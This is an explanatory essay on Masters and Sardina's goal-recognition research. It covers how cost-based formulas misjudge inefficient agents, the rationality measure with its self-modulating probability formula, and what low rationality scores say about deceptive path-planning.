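# Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina on goal recognition for rational and irrational agents

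## How goals are inferred from costs, and how inefficient behaviour misleads the formulas

Goal recognition is the artificial intelligence problem of working out what an agent, which may be a person, a robot or software, is trying to achieve from what it does. The recogniser usually starts with a list of candidate goals and estimates how likely each one is. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) give the example of an airport surveillance system that watches a passenger cross the terminal and estimates which gate they are heading for. Goal recognition is also useful for self-driving vehicles, medical support and social care, according to *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021), a survey of the assumptions that researchers in the field make.

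One of those assumptions is that the agent acts more or less efficiently, but people often do not. The airport passenger may double back for a newspaper and a coffee, and someone else may be drunk or trying to mislead observers. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Masters and Sardina (2019) examined two leading formulas under these conditions and found that both give perverse answers. They extended the work in *Expecting the unexpected* (Masters and Sardiña, 2021), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, still count the efficiency assumption as a restriction that existing methods often share.

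Peta Masters was an actor and writer for years before she turned to computer science. She wrote her doctoral thesis on goal recognition and deception in path-planning at RMIT University in Melbourne, where Sebastian Sardina was one of her supervisors. She now works at King's College London, and her research still centres on deception.

Researchers traditionally divide goal recognition into three settings, according to the agent's attitude to its observer. In *keyhole* recognition, the agent does not know or care that anyone is watching. In *intended* recognition, it cooperates and tries to make its goal plain. In *deceptive* or adversarial recognition, it hides its goal or feigns another. Masters and Vered point out that these labels describe what the observer believes about the agent, and that an observer who always assumes the keyhole setting is naive. Most cost-based systems are naive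 in this sense, because their designers assume honest, efficient behaviour and base their formulas on that assumption.

### From costs to probabilities

Older recognisers compared an agent's actions with a stored library of plans. Cost-based recognisers instead generate plans as needed, using a planner, a program that searches for low-cost sequences of actions. Their inputs are a model of the domain (which states exist, which actions lead from one to another, and what each action costs), a starting state, the candidate goals and the observations so far.

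For each goal, the planner finds the *optimal cost*, which is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal from the starting state. It also finds the *cost through the observations*, which is the lowest cost of any such plan that includes every observed action in the order observed. The plan may include other actions in between, since the observer may have missed some. If the agent has strayed from the best route to a goal, the cost through the observations exceeds the optimal cost, and the excess measures how badly the behaviour fits that goal.

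Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner first used this idea in 2009 as a strict filter. They kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it contained the observations, so a single wasted step could eliminate every candidate. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), they replaced the filter with a probability distribution. In their example, a walker on a grid reaches one of six possible goals by a path that is optimal for none of them. The 2009 method would have rejected all six, while the new one ranks them at every step and settles on the right goal towards the end. So their formula was meant from the start to tolerate some inefficiency.

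Ramírez and Geffner's formula uses the *cost difference*, which is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observations minus the cost of the cheapest plan that does *not* include them. Comparing against a plan that avoids the observations can separate goals that the optimal cost alone cannot. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a walker who can move only up, down or sideways and whose first step is up. Three goals lie above, one directly overhead and the others off to either side. The step is on an optimal route to all three. The walker could have reached either side goal at the same cost by starting sideways, but avoiding the step would have meant a detour on the way to the goal overhead. The step is therefore more likely if the walker is heading for the goal overhead, so that goal deserves the higher probability. Such cases are rare. In their paper on navigation, Masters and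 Sardina showed that the optimal cost can replace the cost of the avoiding plan except where the observations fit an optimal route to several goals and the only optimal route to one of them.

The step from cost difference to probability needs two assumptions. An agent's chance of following a plan falls exponentially as the plan's cost rises, and the cheapest plan of each kind stands in for all the rest. Given a goal, the chance of seeing the observations is then proportional to exp(−β × cost through the observations), and the chance of not seeing them to exp(−β × cost of avoiding them). Those two chances must add up to 1, which fixes the first of them at 1 / (1 + exp(β × cost difference)). Bayes' rule does the rest. If all the goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a goal g given observations o is

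P(g | o) = α / (1 + exp(β × cost difference)),

where α is whatever constant makes the probabilities of all the goals sum to 1. The *rate parameter* β sets how sharply cost differences separate the goals. Near zero it makes them all about equally likely. The system's developer chooses it, and Ramírez's own code used 1.

Vered, Kaminka and Biham, in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring* (2016), worked on continuous movement, where observations arrive one at a time, and took a ratio instead:

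P(g | o) = α × optimal cost / cost through the observations.

If an agent is exactly on course for a goal, that goal scores 1 before the rescaling by α, and every detour lowers the score. Vered and colleagues had evidence from earlier research that such a ratio agrees with human judgements of intention, and they worried that plain differences would mislead when some goals are much farther away than others. They tested the ratio against a difference-based score on twelve navigation problems in a three-dimensional space. The ratio did better on all three measures, including how early the recogniser settled on the right goal and how often it ranked that goal first. Half of the paths contained a deliberate detour past other goals, so the ratio can cope with moderately inefficient behaviour. The failures described below appear when behaviour is more inefficient.

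### Irrational whatever the goal

Masters and Sardina use "rational" to mean sensitive to cost, with an optimal plan as the fully rational extreme. The word needs defining because, as Masters and Vered found, some authors use it for strictly optimal agents and others for agents that merely prefer lower-cost plans. Masters and Vered also note that the observer nearly always judges efficiency by its own cost model, which the agent may not share. For instance, in the experiments of *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the agent takes the best path on a cost map that only it can see, so the path may look wasteful to the observer.

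A more basic difficulty is that inefficiency is relative to a goal, which the observer does not know. Masters and Sardina explain this with a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. The cook peels potatoes and fills a pan with water, which is close to a perfect plan for boiled potatoes but a growing waste of effort for eggs or soup. Nobody can call the behaviour irrational without knowing which dish the cook is making. Any agent that makes good progress towards one goal will usually look less and less efficient with respect to the others.

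Now suppose the cook heats the oven, which none of the three dishes needs. The observer can call this wasteful without knowing the goal, because it is wasteful whichever dish the cook is making. The observer can also call it wasteful to get out the frying pan, then peel potatoes, then open a can of soup, because each action suits some dish but the whole sequence suits none. Masters and Sardina compare this with the logic of belief, in which a person believes a proposition if it holds in every world they consider possible. In the same way, they say, an observer believes a plan is irrational if it is irrational for every goal.

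Their definitions compare two observation sequences. Sequence o′ is *strictly less rational* than sequence o if every candidate goal costs more to reach through o′ than through o. It is *uniformly less rational* if the extra cost is also the same for every goal. Heating the oven before peeling the potatoes is uniformly less rational than just peeling them, because the oven adds the same unnecessary cost to all three dishes. Compared with having done nothing yet, the muddled sequence of pan, potatoes and soup is strictly less rational, but it is uniformly less rational only if the three steps cost the same.

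In navigation, the simplest uniform case is a roundabout route that ends where a direct one would have. A route that ends elsewhere is also uniform if the agent's remaining distance to each goal is unchanged, or if the agent has zigzagged closer to every goal by the same amount.

### A pointless loop

An example shows how uniform waste affects the two formulas. An agent sets out towards one of three goals, near, middle and far, with optimal costs of 6, 8 and 10. It reaches a point v that lies on an optimal route to the near goal but off the best routes to the others, so the cheapest routes through v cost 6, 10 and 14. It then walks in a circle of cost 10, returning to v. The example sets β to 1 and assumes that, for each goal, the cheapest plan avoiding the observations costs the same as the optimal one. For the near goal, this requires a second, equally short route.

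The circle is no evidence for any particular goal, so an observer might reasonably leave the probabilities unchanged. Masters and Sardina would go further and let them even out, because an agent that wastes this much effort is clearly not trying to be efficient, and reasoning that assumes efficiency is therefore somewhat less reliable. The two formulas neither leave the probabilities unchanged nor even them out.

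| | Near goal | Middle goal | Far goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal cost | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Cost through v | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Cost through v and the loop | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Ramírez–Geffner probability at v | 0.785 | 0.187 | 0.028 |
| Ramírez–Geffner probability after the loop | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Vered–Kaminka probability at v | 0.398 | 0.318 | 0.284 |
| Vered–Kaminka probability after the loop | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.350 |

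When the agent walks in a circle, the Ramírez–Geffner formula raises the probability of the leading goal from 0.785 to 0.867. Under the Vered–Kaminka ratio, the lead passes from the near goal to the far one, although the agent has moved no closer to the far goal. Masters and Sardina proved that neither result is peculiar to these numbers.

In Theorem 3.3, Masters and Sardina show that if a goal is the most probable under one observation sequence, the Ramírez–Geffner formula gives it an even higher probability under any sequence that is uniformly less rational. This holds even if the second sequence is only slightly less efficient.

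The 1 in the denominator causes this. If a stands for exp(β × cost difference), each goal's score before rescaling is 1 / (1 + a). At v the near goal has a cost difference of 0, so a is 1 and the added 1 halves the score compared with 1 / a. For the middle goal, a is about 7.4 and the reduction is 12 per cent. For the far goal, a is about 55 and the reduction is under 2 per cent. The formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near its top, so the leading goal's score is reduced by the largest proportion. The loop then adds 10 to every cost difference. The smallest a is now about 22,000, so the added 1 has almost no effect on any goal's score, including the leader's.

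Before rescaling, the fall in the near goal's score from 0.5 to about 0.00005 is a sign that something has gone wrong. Rescaling removes that sign by multiplying all three scores back up until they sum to 1. It keeps only the ratios between the scores, which have shifted in favour of the leading goal.

If no cost difference is negative, uniform waste can at most double the odds of the leading goal against any rival. In the example, it almost doubles the odds of near against far, from about 28 to 1 to about 55 to 1.

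The theorem also depends on a condition that Masters and Sardina do not state. They define uniform waste by the cost through the observations, but the formula uses the cost difference, which also depends on the cost of avoiding them. In Ramírez and Geffner's example, with β at 1, a single upward step gives the goal overhead a probability of 0.47, because avoiding the step would cost 2 extra. If the walker then steps back down and up again, walking straight up counts as a way of avoiding the observed sequence. Avoiding it therefore no longer costs extra, all three goals have a cost difference of 2, and the probability of the goal overhead drops to one third. This is the same rare case in which the optimal cost cannot stand in for the cost of the avoiding plan. The theorem holds when it can, as in the three-goal example.

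Theorem 3.3 is consistent with the principle on which Ramírez and Geffner built their formula, that a lower cost difference means a higher probability. The principle ranks the goals within a single recognition problem, and that ranking still holds. Near is more probable than middle, and middle more probable than far, both at v and after the loop. The theorem shows a fault in how the probabilities change between two recognition problems with different observations. After the loop every cost difference is larger, yet one probability has gone up.

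The ratio is worse in this respect. By Theorem 3.4, if one goal has a higher optimal cost than another, a large enough amount of uniform waste will make the first goal the more probable of the two. Each goal's score is a fraction whose numerator, the goal's optimal cost, stays fixed while the waste adds the same amount to every denominator. All the scores fall, but the one with the largest numerator falls most slowly.

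In the three-goal example, a loop of cost 6 gives scores of 6/12, 8/16 and 10/20, so the goals tie. Any longer loop makes the far goal the most probable. If the agent circled for ever, the probabilities would approach 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, in proportion to the optimal costs, and the agent's path would no longer affect them. The principle about cost differences fails here within a single problem. After the loop of cost 10, the far goal has the largest cost difference, 14 against 10 for the near goal, yet it is still ranked most probable.

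### Loops and zigzags on a grid

Masters and Sardina ran both formulas on an 11-by-11 grid with three goals, where a straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. One simulated agent follows what looks like an optimal path to goal 1 until it reaches a cell v, then repeatedly loops back to v. At β = 0.1, the Ramírez–Geffner probability of goal 1 rises from 0.420 on the first visit to 0.466 on the second and 0.482 by the tenth. At β = 1, it starts at 0.969 and rises to 0.984.

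Another agent only makes loops from its starting cell, so its path gives no hint of a destination. The Ramírez–Geffner formula sensibly keeps the probability of each of the three goals at one third, but the ratio raises the probability of goal 1, the farthest away, to 0.370 by the agent's third visit to its starting cell.

The zigzag path is harder for both formulas. The agent again heads for goal 1 as far as v, then veers off and wanders through four more marked points. With β = 1, the Ramírez–Geffner formula gives goal 1 a probability of 0.97 at v and goal 3 a probability of 0.98 at the next point. At the remaining three points it favours goal 2 (0.61), goal 1 (0.995) and goal 3 (0.61). A guard who acted on the 0.98 would have been in the wrong place a few steps later, and could not have told from the output that the agent's path was erratic.

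The ratio gives steadier results on this path, but for a bad reason. From the third marked point onwards, it ranks goal 1 first wherever the agent is, because the accumulated waste makes the other differences between goals matter less than goal 1's large numerator. At the last point, the Ramírez–Geffner formula ranks goal 1 last, at 0.02. The ratio also gives low probabilities when the agent behaves well. At v, where the agent appears to be on a perfect course for goal 1, the ratio gives that goal only 0.45, so a system that raises an alarm only above 0.5 would not react.

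Another result by Masters and Sardina explains the swings. In their navigation paper, they proved that for path-planning, the order in which a cost-difference formula ranks the goals depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The cost through the observations is the cost of the path walked so far plus the cost of the cheapest path from the current position to the goal. The path walked so far is the same for every goal, so it cannot affect the ranking. Airport security staff can therefore spot-check a passenger without having tracked their route. The ranking is also the same whether the passenger walked directly to that spot or wandered for an hour first.

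That hour changes the Ramírez–Geffner probabilities only through the small rise described by Theorem 3.3, which is in the wrong direction. Masters and Sardina's remedy begins by removing the 1 from the denominator, which eliminates the rise. This does not make the probabilities even out, though. In the three-goal example, the near goal's probability would be 0.867 before the loop and would stay there however long the agent circled.

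## The rationality measure and the self-modulating formula

The probabilities even out only if β falls when the agent wastes effort. Ramírez noted in his doctoral thesis that a developer could soften the assumption of rationality by choosing a lower β, but the developer has to choose it before seeing how the agent behaves. Masters and Sardina instead compute β from the observations, using a score they call the *rationality measure*, or RM.

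### The best ratio over all the goals

The score comes from Vered and colleagues' ratio of optimal cost to cost through the observations. That ratio ranks goals badly when behaviour is wasteful, but before rescaling the ratios contain useful information. If the agent's behaviour suits none of the goals, all of them are low. The RM is the highest of these unscaled ratios:

RM = the maximum, over all candidate goals, of (optimal cost / cost through the observations).

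It equals 1 when the observations fit an optimal plan for at least one goal, and it approaches 0 as waste builds up.

Masters and Sardina take the maximum because an efficient agent normally looks inefficient for every goal but its own. At v in the three-goal example, the ratios for the near, middle and far goals are 1, 0.8 and 0.71. Their average, 0.84, would penalise an agent for walking perfectly towards the near goal, and the minimum would penalise it more. The maximum is the ratio for whichever goal makes the agent look most efficient. A cook who peels potatoes therefore scores close to 1, the ratio for boiled potatoes, while a cook who has also heated the oven scores less than 1 for every dish.

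This makes the RM an upper bound on the agent's efficiency, provided that the true goal is on the list and the observer has the costs right. The agent's whole journey will cost at least as much as the lowest-cost plan through the observations, so its efficiency for the true goal cannot exceed the RM. The agent's efficiency may be much lower, since it may have wasted effort while unobserved or may be heading for a goal that its behaviour suits badly.

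If one observation sequence is strictly less rational than another, its RM is lower, because every denominator is larger and the numerators are the same. The converse does not hold, and Masters and Sardina point out that an agent with a low RM may still be heading for one particular goal by a roundabout route. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses a related idea, also scoring how efficiently the observed actions serve the available goals.

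### From the measure to the probabilities

With equal priors, the new formula is

P(g | o) = α × exp(−β × cost difference), where β = RM^γ.

The exponential replaces Ramírez and Geffner's sigmoid. Without the sigmoid's added 1 in the denominator, uniform waste no longer favours the leading goal. The computed β flattens the distribution as the RM falls. The positive constant γ sets how fast confidence drops. The developer must still choose γ, but it has no effect while the agent behaves efficiently, because the RM is then 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1.

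In the three-goal example, the RM is 1 when the agent first reaches v. After the loop of cost 10, the three ratios are 6/16, 8/20 and 10/24, so the RM is 10/24, or about 0.417. The table gives the resulting probabilities for three values of γ.

| | β | Near goal | Middle goal | Far goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At v, any γ | 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| After the loop, γ = 1 | 0.417 | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
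| After the loop, γ = 2 | 0.174 | 0.453 | 0.320 | 0.226 |
| After the loop, γ = 4 | 0.030 | 0.354 | 0.333 | 0.313 |

With γ at 2, the value that Masters and Sardina use in their own examples, the near goal still leads after the loop, but its probability falls below half. A smaller loop, of cost 1, would lower it only from 0.867 to 0.779. Masters and Sardina give no method for choosing γ, although the table shows that the same loop leaves the near goal a clear favourite at γ = 1 and barely ahead at γ = 4.

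The near goal ranks first after the loop, but the RM now comes from the far goal, which has the highest ratio. The ratio's bias towards distant goals therefore still affects the recogniser's confidence through β, but it can no longer change which goal ranks first.

Fixing β at 1 for efficient behaviour makes the probabilities depend on the unit of cost, a drawback that Masters and Sardina do not discuss. The RM is a ratio, so changing the unit does not affect it, but it does change the cost differences. If the observer counted in half-steps instead of steps, every cost in the three-goal example would double, and the near goal's probability at v would rise from 0.867 to 0.982 with no new evidence. In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the developer could compensate by halving β. In the new formula, adjusting γ would not help, because γ has no effect when the RM is 1. Multiplying RM^γ by a second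 constant would fix the problem, but the developer would have to choose its value.

The RM requires little extra computation. It uses the optimal cost of each goal, which does not depend on the observations, so a system can calculate these costs once and store them.

### The grid scenarios again

Masters and Sardina tested the new formula, with γ set to 2, on the two paths that had exposed the faults in the old formulas. When the agent loops back to v on its way to goal 1, that goal's probability now falls instead of rising. It is 0.984 on the first visit, 0.575 after one loop, 0.430 after two and 0.338 by the tenth visit, when the three goals are almost equally probable.

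The first drop is steep because each loop is long, nearly one and a half times the length of the optimal path to goal 1, as calculated from the published β of 0.165.

For the agent that only loops around its starting cell, the probabilities correctly stay at one third each. But β falls to 0.264 and then to 0.120, so it reflects the wasted movement even when the probabilities are already equal.

The results are more mixed on the zigzag path. The table shows the most probable goal at each of the five marked points, with its probability under the Ramírez–Geffner formula (β = 1) and under the new formula.

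| Marked point | Most probable goal | Ramírez–Geffner | New formula | β in the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (v) | Goal 1 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 1 |
| Second | Goal 3 | 0.984 | 0.628 | 0.226 |
| Third | Goal 2 | 0.605 | 0.389 | 0.172 |
| Fourth | Goal 1 | 0.995 | 0.602 | 0.153 |
| Fifth | Goal 3 | 0.607 | 0.364 | 0.072 |

At the last point, the gap between the most and least likely goals is 0.07 under Masters and Sardina's formula, compared with 0.58 under the old one. That is a large improvement for anyone who would have acted on the 0.995 one point earlier. But the most likely goal still changes at every point. Masters and Sardina list "avoiding oscillation between incompatible decisions" among the benefits of their approach, but whether it does this depends on the threshold for acting. A guard who moves only when a goal exceeds 0.7 would go to goal 1 at the first point and not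 move again. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would go to goal 1, then goal 3, then back to goal 1.

### What the theorems establish

The swings remain because Masters and Sardina designed the formula to keep the old rankings. In Theorem 4.2, they show that it puts the goals in the same order as the Ramírez–Geffner formula. Within a single recognition problem, β is the same for every goal, so changing it moves the probabilities closer together or further apart without reordering them. Removing the 1 doesn't reorder them either. If the old formula ranks the wrong goal first, the new one does too, but it usually gives that goal a lower probability when the behaviour is wasteful.

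Theorem 4.2 requires equal priors, which Masters and Sardina leave out of their formulas for legibility. Suppose the observer initially thought the middle goal twice as likely as each of the others. At v, the near goal would still be the most probable. After the loop, with γ at 2, the middle goal would overtake it, by 0.485 to 0.343, whereas the Ramírez–Geffner formula would still rank the near goal first. The new formula's result is reasonable, because the observer should rely more on prior beliefs when actions become poor evidence. As β approaches zero, the new formula's probabilities approach the priors, so they become equal only if the priors were equal.

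By Theorem 4.1, if one observation sequence is strictly less rational than another, its β is lower, and β never exceeds 1. The theorem is correct and follows directly from the behaviour of the RM.

The result that Masters and Sardina call important, Theorem 4.3, is false as stated in their 2019 paper. According to the theorem, if one observation sequence is strictly less rational than another, then any two goals that the formula can still distinguish under the less rational sequence must be closer in probability under that sequence than under the other.

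Their own looping agent is a counterexample. On its first visit to v, goal 2 has a probability of 0.0156 and goal 3 has 0.0001, a gap of 0.0155. After one loop, the probabilities are 0.2906 and 0.1342, and the gap has grown tenfold to 0.1564. The gap grows because the leading goal falls from 0.984 to 0.575, and goal 2 gains more of the lost probability than goal 3. In the three-goal example with γ at 1, the loop also widens the gap between the middle and far goals, from 0.101 to 0.151.

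The error is in the last step of the proof sketch, where Masters and Sardina say that lowering β reduces the difference between probabilities. Lowering β brings the ratio between two probabilities closer to 1, but the difference between them can still grow if both are rising from near zero.

A weaker result does hold for uniformly less rational behaviour, provided that the priors are equal and the optimal cost can stand in for the cost of the plan that avoids the observations. Under the new formula, the odds of goal g against goal h are

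exp(−β × (cost difference of g − cost difference of h)).

Uniform waste adds the same amount to both cost differences, so the term in the inner brackets stays the same. Only β changes, and it falls, so the odds between any two goals move towards even. The leading goal's probability falls because its odds against every rival fall, and the last goal's probability rises. The probability of a goal in between may rise at first and fall later. This analysis applies to the pointless loop that prompted the new formula.

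If the waste is strict but not uniform, even this weaker result can fail. Between the third and fourth points of the zigzag, the cost through the observations rises for all three goals and β falls from 0.172 to 0.153, yet the leading probability rises from 0.389 to 0.602. The agent has moved much closer to goal 1 relative to the others, and the change in the cost differences outweighs the small drop in β. The distribution can therefore become sharper while the agent's measured rationality falls. That may be the right response to new evidence about direction, but it contradicts the claim that more erratic behaviour always produces a flatter distribution.

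### Lost confidence, long trips and distant goals

The RM can never rise as observations accumulate. Any plan that includes everything the agent has done so far also includes everything it had done earlier, so the cost of reaching a goal through the observations cannot fall. The optimal costs are fixed, so the ratio of optimal cost to cost through the observations cannot rise for any goal, and neither can the maximum of these ratios.

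Suppose that after its loop the agent in the three-goal example walks straight to the near goal. The RM stays at or below 0.417 throughout the walk, and may fall to 0.375, the near goal's own ratio, as the agent moves away from the other goals. The near goal's probability can still rise, because the cost differences of the other goals keep growing. But with β at 0.174 or less, each extra unit of cost has about a sixth of the weight it had before the loop. Masters and Sardina acknowledge the problem and leave to future work how to restore confidence in an agent that seems to be acting rationally again.

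In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) compute β from the latest step alone, so confidence can rise again. β is 1 if that step lies on an optimal path to the goal ranked most likely just before it, and falls exponentially with any deviation. In their example, an agent zigzags between two goals, and β goes from 0.001 to 1 and then to 0.002 in three consecutive observations.

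Their model describes what a fallible human observer would believe, however, and they did not intend it as a repair for the RM. To imitate confirmation bias, it also carries each step's probabilities forward as the next step's priors. At the end of the example, the agent is standing on goal 2, but the simulated observer gives goal 3 a probability of 0.955. A recogniser meant to find the true goal would need another way to discount past waste, such as giving older observations less weight.

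Because the RM is a ratio, it also depends on the length of the trip. A detour of 4 gives an RM of 0.71 if the optimal path cost is 10 and 0.96 if it is 100. With γ at 2, β is 0.51 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. This is somewhat reasonable, since a short stop for coffee reveals less about a traveller on a long journey. But an agent with a long way to go can waste a good deal of effort before β falls much, and a single cut-off score for "irrational" would treat short and long trips differently.

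The dependence on the list of goals is harder to defend. In the three-goal example, the near goal has a probability of 0.453 after the loop. Suppose a distant fourth candidate is added, with an optimal cost of 90 and a cost through the observations of 104. Its ratio of 90/104, or 0.865, is the highest of the four and so becomes the RM. This raises β from 0.174 to 0.749 and the near goal's probability to 0.755.

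Adding the goal greatly raises the probability the recogniser assigns to a goal at the other end of the map, even though the agent has done nothing new and the formula gives the added goal a probability of only 0.038. Normally, a new candidate takes probability away from the others. An airport could cause such a rise by adding a gate in a distant terminal to its list.

This happens because the RM uses the most favourable interpretation, regardless of how likely it is. A wasted 10 is small relative to a trip of 90, so the loop looks nearly rational if the agent is heading for the remote goal, and the formula then applies the restored confidence to all the goals. If the remote goal had fitted the observations as well as the near goal did, the two would have tied for the lead at 0.447 each.

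### The journal version and the evidence

Masters and Sardiña had shown earlier that, in navigation, an agent's starting point and latest position are enough to rank its possible destinations, although the resulting probabilities differed from those based on the whole path. With the new formula in the 2021 journal version, the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The path walked so far adds the same cost to every goal, and the exponential turns that shared cost into a shared factor. With the optimal cost as the comparison, each goal's score is

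exp(−β × path so far) × exp(−β × (remaining cost − optimal cost)).

The first factor cancels out when the scores are rescaled to sum to 1. The added 1 in the old sigmoid prevented this. In their earlier work on path-planning, Masters and Sardina had to add a large constant to their results to bring the two sets of probabilities close together. They first blamed a loss of numerical precision. In the 2019 paper on irrational agents, they recognised the problem as the distortion of Theorem 3.3 in reverse. Leaving out the path walked so far lowers the cost differences, and the added 1 matters most when those differences are low.

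The two probability distributions match only if they use the same β, and the RM cannot be computed from the latest position alone. β is 1 for an agent that has just arrived at v but 0.174 for one that has looped back to it. Security staff who spot-check a passenger would also need to know how far the passenger has walked, though not by what route. Without that distance, they can rank the gates but cannot tell how much to trust the ranking.

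In 2019, Masters and Sardina supported the formula with proofs and the two grid scenarios, which they constructed to illustrate the problem. Neither scenario specifies the agent's true goal, so neither can measure accuracy. Even if they did, counting how often the top-ranked goal was correct could not distinguish the new formula from Ramírez and Geffner's when priors are equal, because Theorem 4.2 guarantees that both choose the same goal. A calibration test could distinguish them, for instance by checking whether goals given a probability of 0.45 turn out to be the true goal about 45 per cent of the time. The test would need many agents with known goals and varying degrees of inefficiency, and it would also give developers a basis for choosing γ.

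## What a low rationality score says about deception

Masters and Sardina suggest that a system whose confidence drops when an agent wastes effort could also raise an alarm. It could flag possible deceptive intent when its confidence falls below a chosen level. If an agent's RM is very low, the system could request extra surveillance, perhaps by a person, the next time that agent appears.

The RM makes a better trigger for an alarm than confidence does. With equal priors, confidence is lowest before the agent has moved, so an alarm based on confidence alone would go off for every passenger who enters the terminal. Confidence also stays low while an agent follows an efficient route that several goals share, and it can rise while waste accumulates, as it does between the third and fourth points of the zigzag. The RM starts at 1, stays there on any efficient route and never rises after a fall.

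### From waste to deceit

A low RM means that, by the observer's calculation, the agent's actions are inefficient for every goal on the list. The argument for treating this as a sign of deception is that an agent that wastes this much effort probably has a reason, and a likely reason is that it wants to mislead the observer.

Only the first step follows from the definition of the RM. The second requires the observer to have the right costs and a complete list of goals. Suppose the shortest way to a gate costs 10 but includes a staircase, and a traveller with heavy luggage takes a ramp at a cost of 15. If no other gate fits the route better, the RM is 0.67, although the traveller chose the best route they could manage. In the case of the cook who peels potatoes and heats the oven, the RM returns to 1 if the observer adds roast potatoes to the list of dishes. A faulty sensor can also lower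 the score by recording steps that the agent never took.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how researchers use the concept, calls such cases perceived irrationality. An agent may look irrational only because the observer does not know its goals or what it finds rewarding. The survey gives the example of software that learns by trial and error and takes random actions on purpose, in case one turns out better than what it already does.

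Even if the waste is real, deception is only one explanation. Masters and Sardina list agents that are "mad or drunk" alongside deceivers and agents with unexpected costs. In the three-goal example, the loop lowers the RM by the same amount whether the agent is lost, killing time or trying to draw a guard away, so the observer cannot use the score to tell these cases apart.

How often a low score means deception therefore depends on how common deceivers are. Suppose that one passenger in 1,000 is hiding their destination, and that a low score goes to 80 per cent of these deceivers and to 5 per cent of honest passengers, who may be lost or looking for coffee. Only about one in 63 of the low-scoring passengers would be a deceiver. These figures are invented, but in any setting with few deceivers and many distracted people, most of those with low scores will be honest.

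Masters and Sardina claim only that a low score makes deception a possibility, which is enough to justify the human surveillance they suggest. Staff who investigate can help a lost traveller as well as question a suspicious one. An automatic response that treated every low score as a sign of hostile intent would be much harder to defend.

### Deceivers who waste little

A deceiver can also keep a high score. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina define a step as deceptive if some other goal looks at least as probable as the real one. They borrow a distinction between *hiding the real* and *showing the false* from theorists of military and diplomatic deception. Every deceptive step hides the real goal, and it also shows the false if another goal looks strictly more probable. They measure showing the false by the gap in probability between the leading false goal and the real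 one, and hiding the real by entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread.

Under the definition, a path can be deceptive even if the agent neither intends to deceive nor takes a wasteful route. With equal priors, every journey is deceptive at its start because no goal is yet more probable than the others, so an honest passenger who has just arrived counts as deceptive. Masters and Sardina point out that a path can be both deceptive and optimal, for instance where the best routes to several goals coincide.

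In the three-goal example, suppose the agent wants the far goal but walks to v first. The RM is 1 there, so the new formula concentrates probability as strongly as it can, giving the near goal 0.867 and the real goal 0.016. The detour lengthens the agent's journey from 10 to at least 14, but the RM does not begin to fall until the agent turns away from the near goal. If it then walks straight to the far goal, the RM never drops below 10/14, or 0.714, so a guard whose alarm was set to go off below 0.7 would get no warning.

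If the agent circles at v before turning, it loses some of its advantage. With γ at 2, a loop of cost 10 shrinks the gap between the near goal and the far one from 0.851 to 0.227. The self-modulating formula therefore protects most against deceivers who waste effort. But when priors are equal, it ranks goals in the same order as the Ramírez–Geffner formula, so any step that is deceptive under that formula is still deceptive under the new one.

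The flatter probabilities also have a disadvantage for the observer. Masters and Sardina's 2017 paper describes the aim of "hiding the real" as leaving observers no better informed than if they had seen nothing. An agent that wanders for long enough achieves this against the new formula, and because the RM cannot recover, the recogniser's probabilities stay flat for the rest of the journey. Still, an observer is better off knowing that the path reveals little than trusting a false probability of 0.98.

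An agent can hide its goal without taking a much longer route. Masters and Sardina compared routes on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with several possible destinations. The shortest routes that hid the real goal for as long as possible were about 15 per cent longer than the shortest routes overall, averaging 248.7 against 215.9. A route that much longer than the shortest has an RM of at least 0.87. Once the agent is close enough to its real goal, that goal becomes the most probable whatever route the agent took, but by then the observer may have little time to respond.

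### What people draw when they try to deceive

Masters and Sardina's 2019 paper cites an experiment to link deception with inefficiency. They summarize it as showing that people who draw a path to deceive typically choose a very inefficient one, such as a spiral or zigzag. The experiment's results were more mixed than this summary suggests.

In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories* (2006), Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson asked about two dozen graduate students to draw routes on simple maps. Each map had a starting point and three circles, one of which was the target. The students drew the route they would normally take and, on separate sheets, a route that would not reveal the target. Three researchers then coded the deceptive drawings for 38 features.

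Depending on the layout, 72 to 80 per cent of these drawings began with a move away from the target, and 52 to 76 per cent contained a U-turn. Most were therefore wasteful, whereas the normal routes were mostly straight lines. But horizontal zigzags appeared in only 4 to 32 per cent of drawings, vertical ones in 5 to 39 per cent, and concentric circles in fewer than 10 per cent. Going straight to a decoy first was much more common in three of the four layouts, at 61 to 73 per cent of drawings. Such a path has an RM of 1 until it reaches the decoy. One student described pretending to attack another target and turning away at the last minute.

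The instructions told the students to be creative, which probably encouraged extravagant drawings. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that some drawings were blatantly suspicious, and they think the students may have imagined a camera that watched only some of the time. In a companion experiment, reported in *Towards deceptive intention* (2006), Jian, Matsuka and colleagues asked 33 people to deceive a hypothetical surveillance system while also concealing suspicious movement. Most participants thought avoiding suspicion mattered more than deceiving, which is a good reason not to draw spirals.

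Neither experiment shows how often wasteful movement is deceptive. The students' normal routes came from people who knew exactly where they were going, and none of them were lost, distracted or running an errand. An airport would need to tell people who are doing those things apart from deceivers.

### The observer's own mistakes

In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters and colleagues used a self-adjusting β to model confirmation bias, a human observer's tendency to hold on to an existing belief. In this model, β is low when the agent's latest step is unexpected, and the observer then keeps their previous belief. This is almost the opposite of what a low β does in the formula based on the RM, where it makes the observer less sure.

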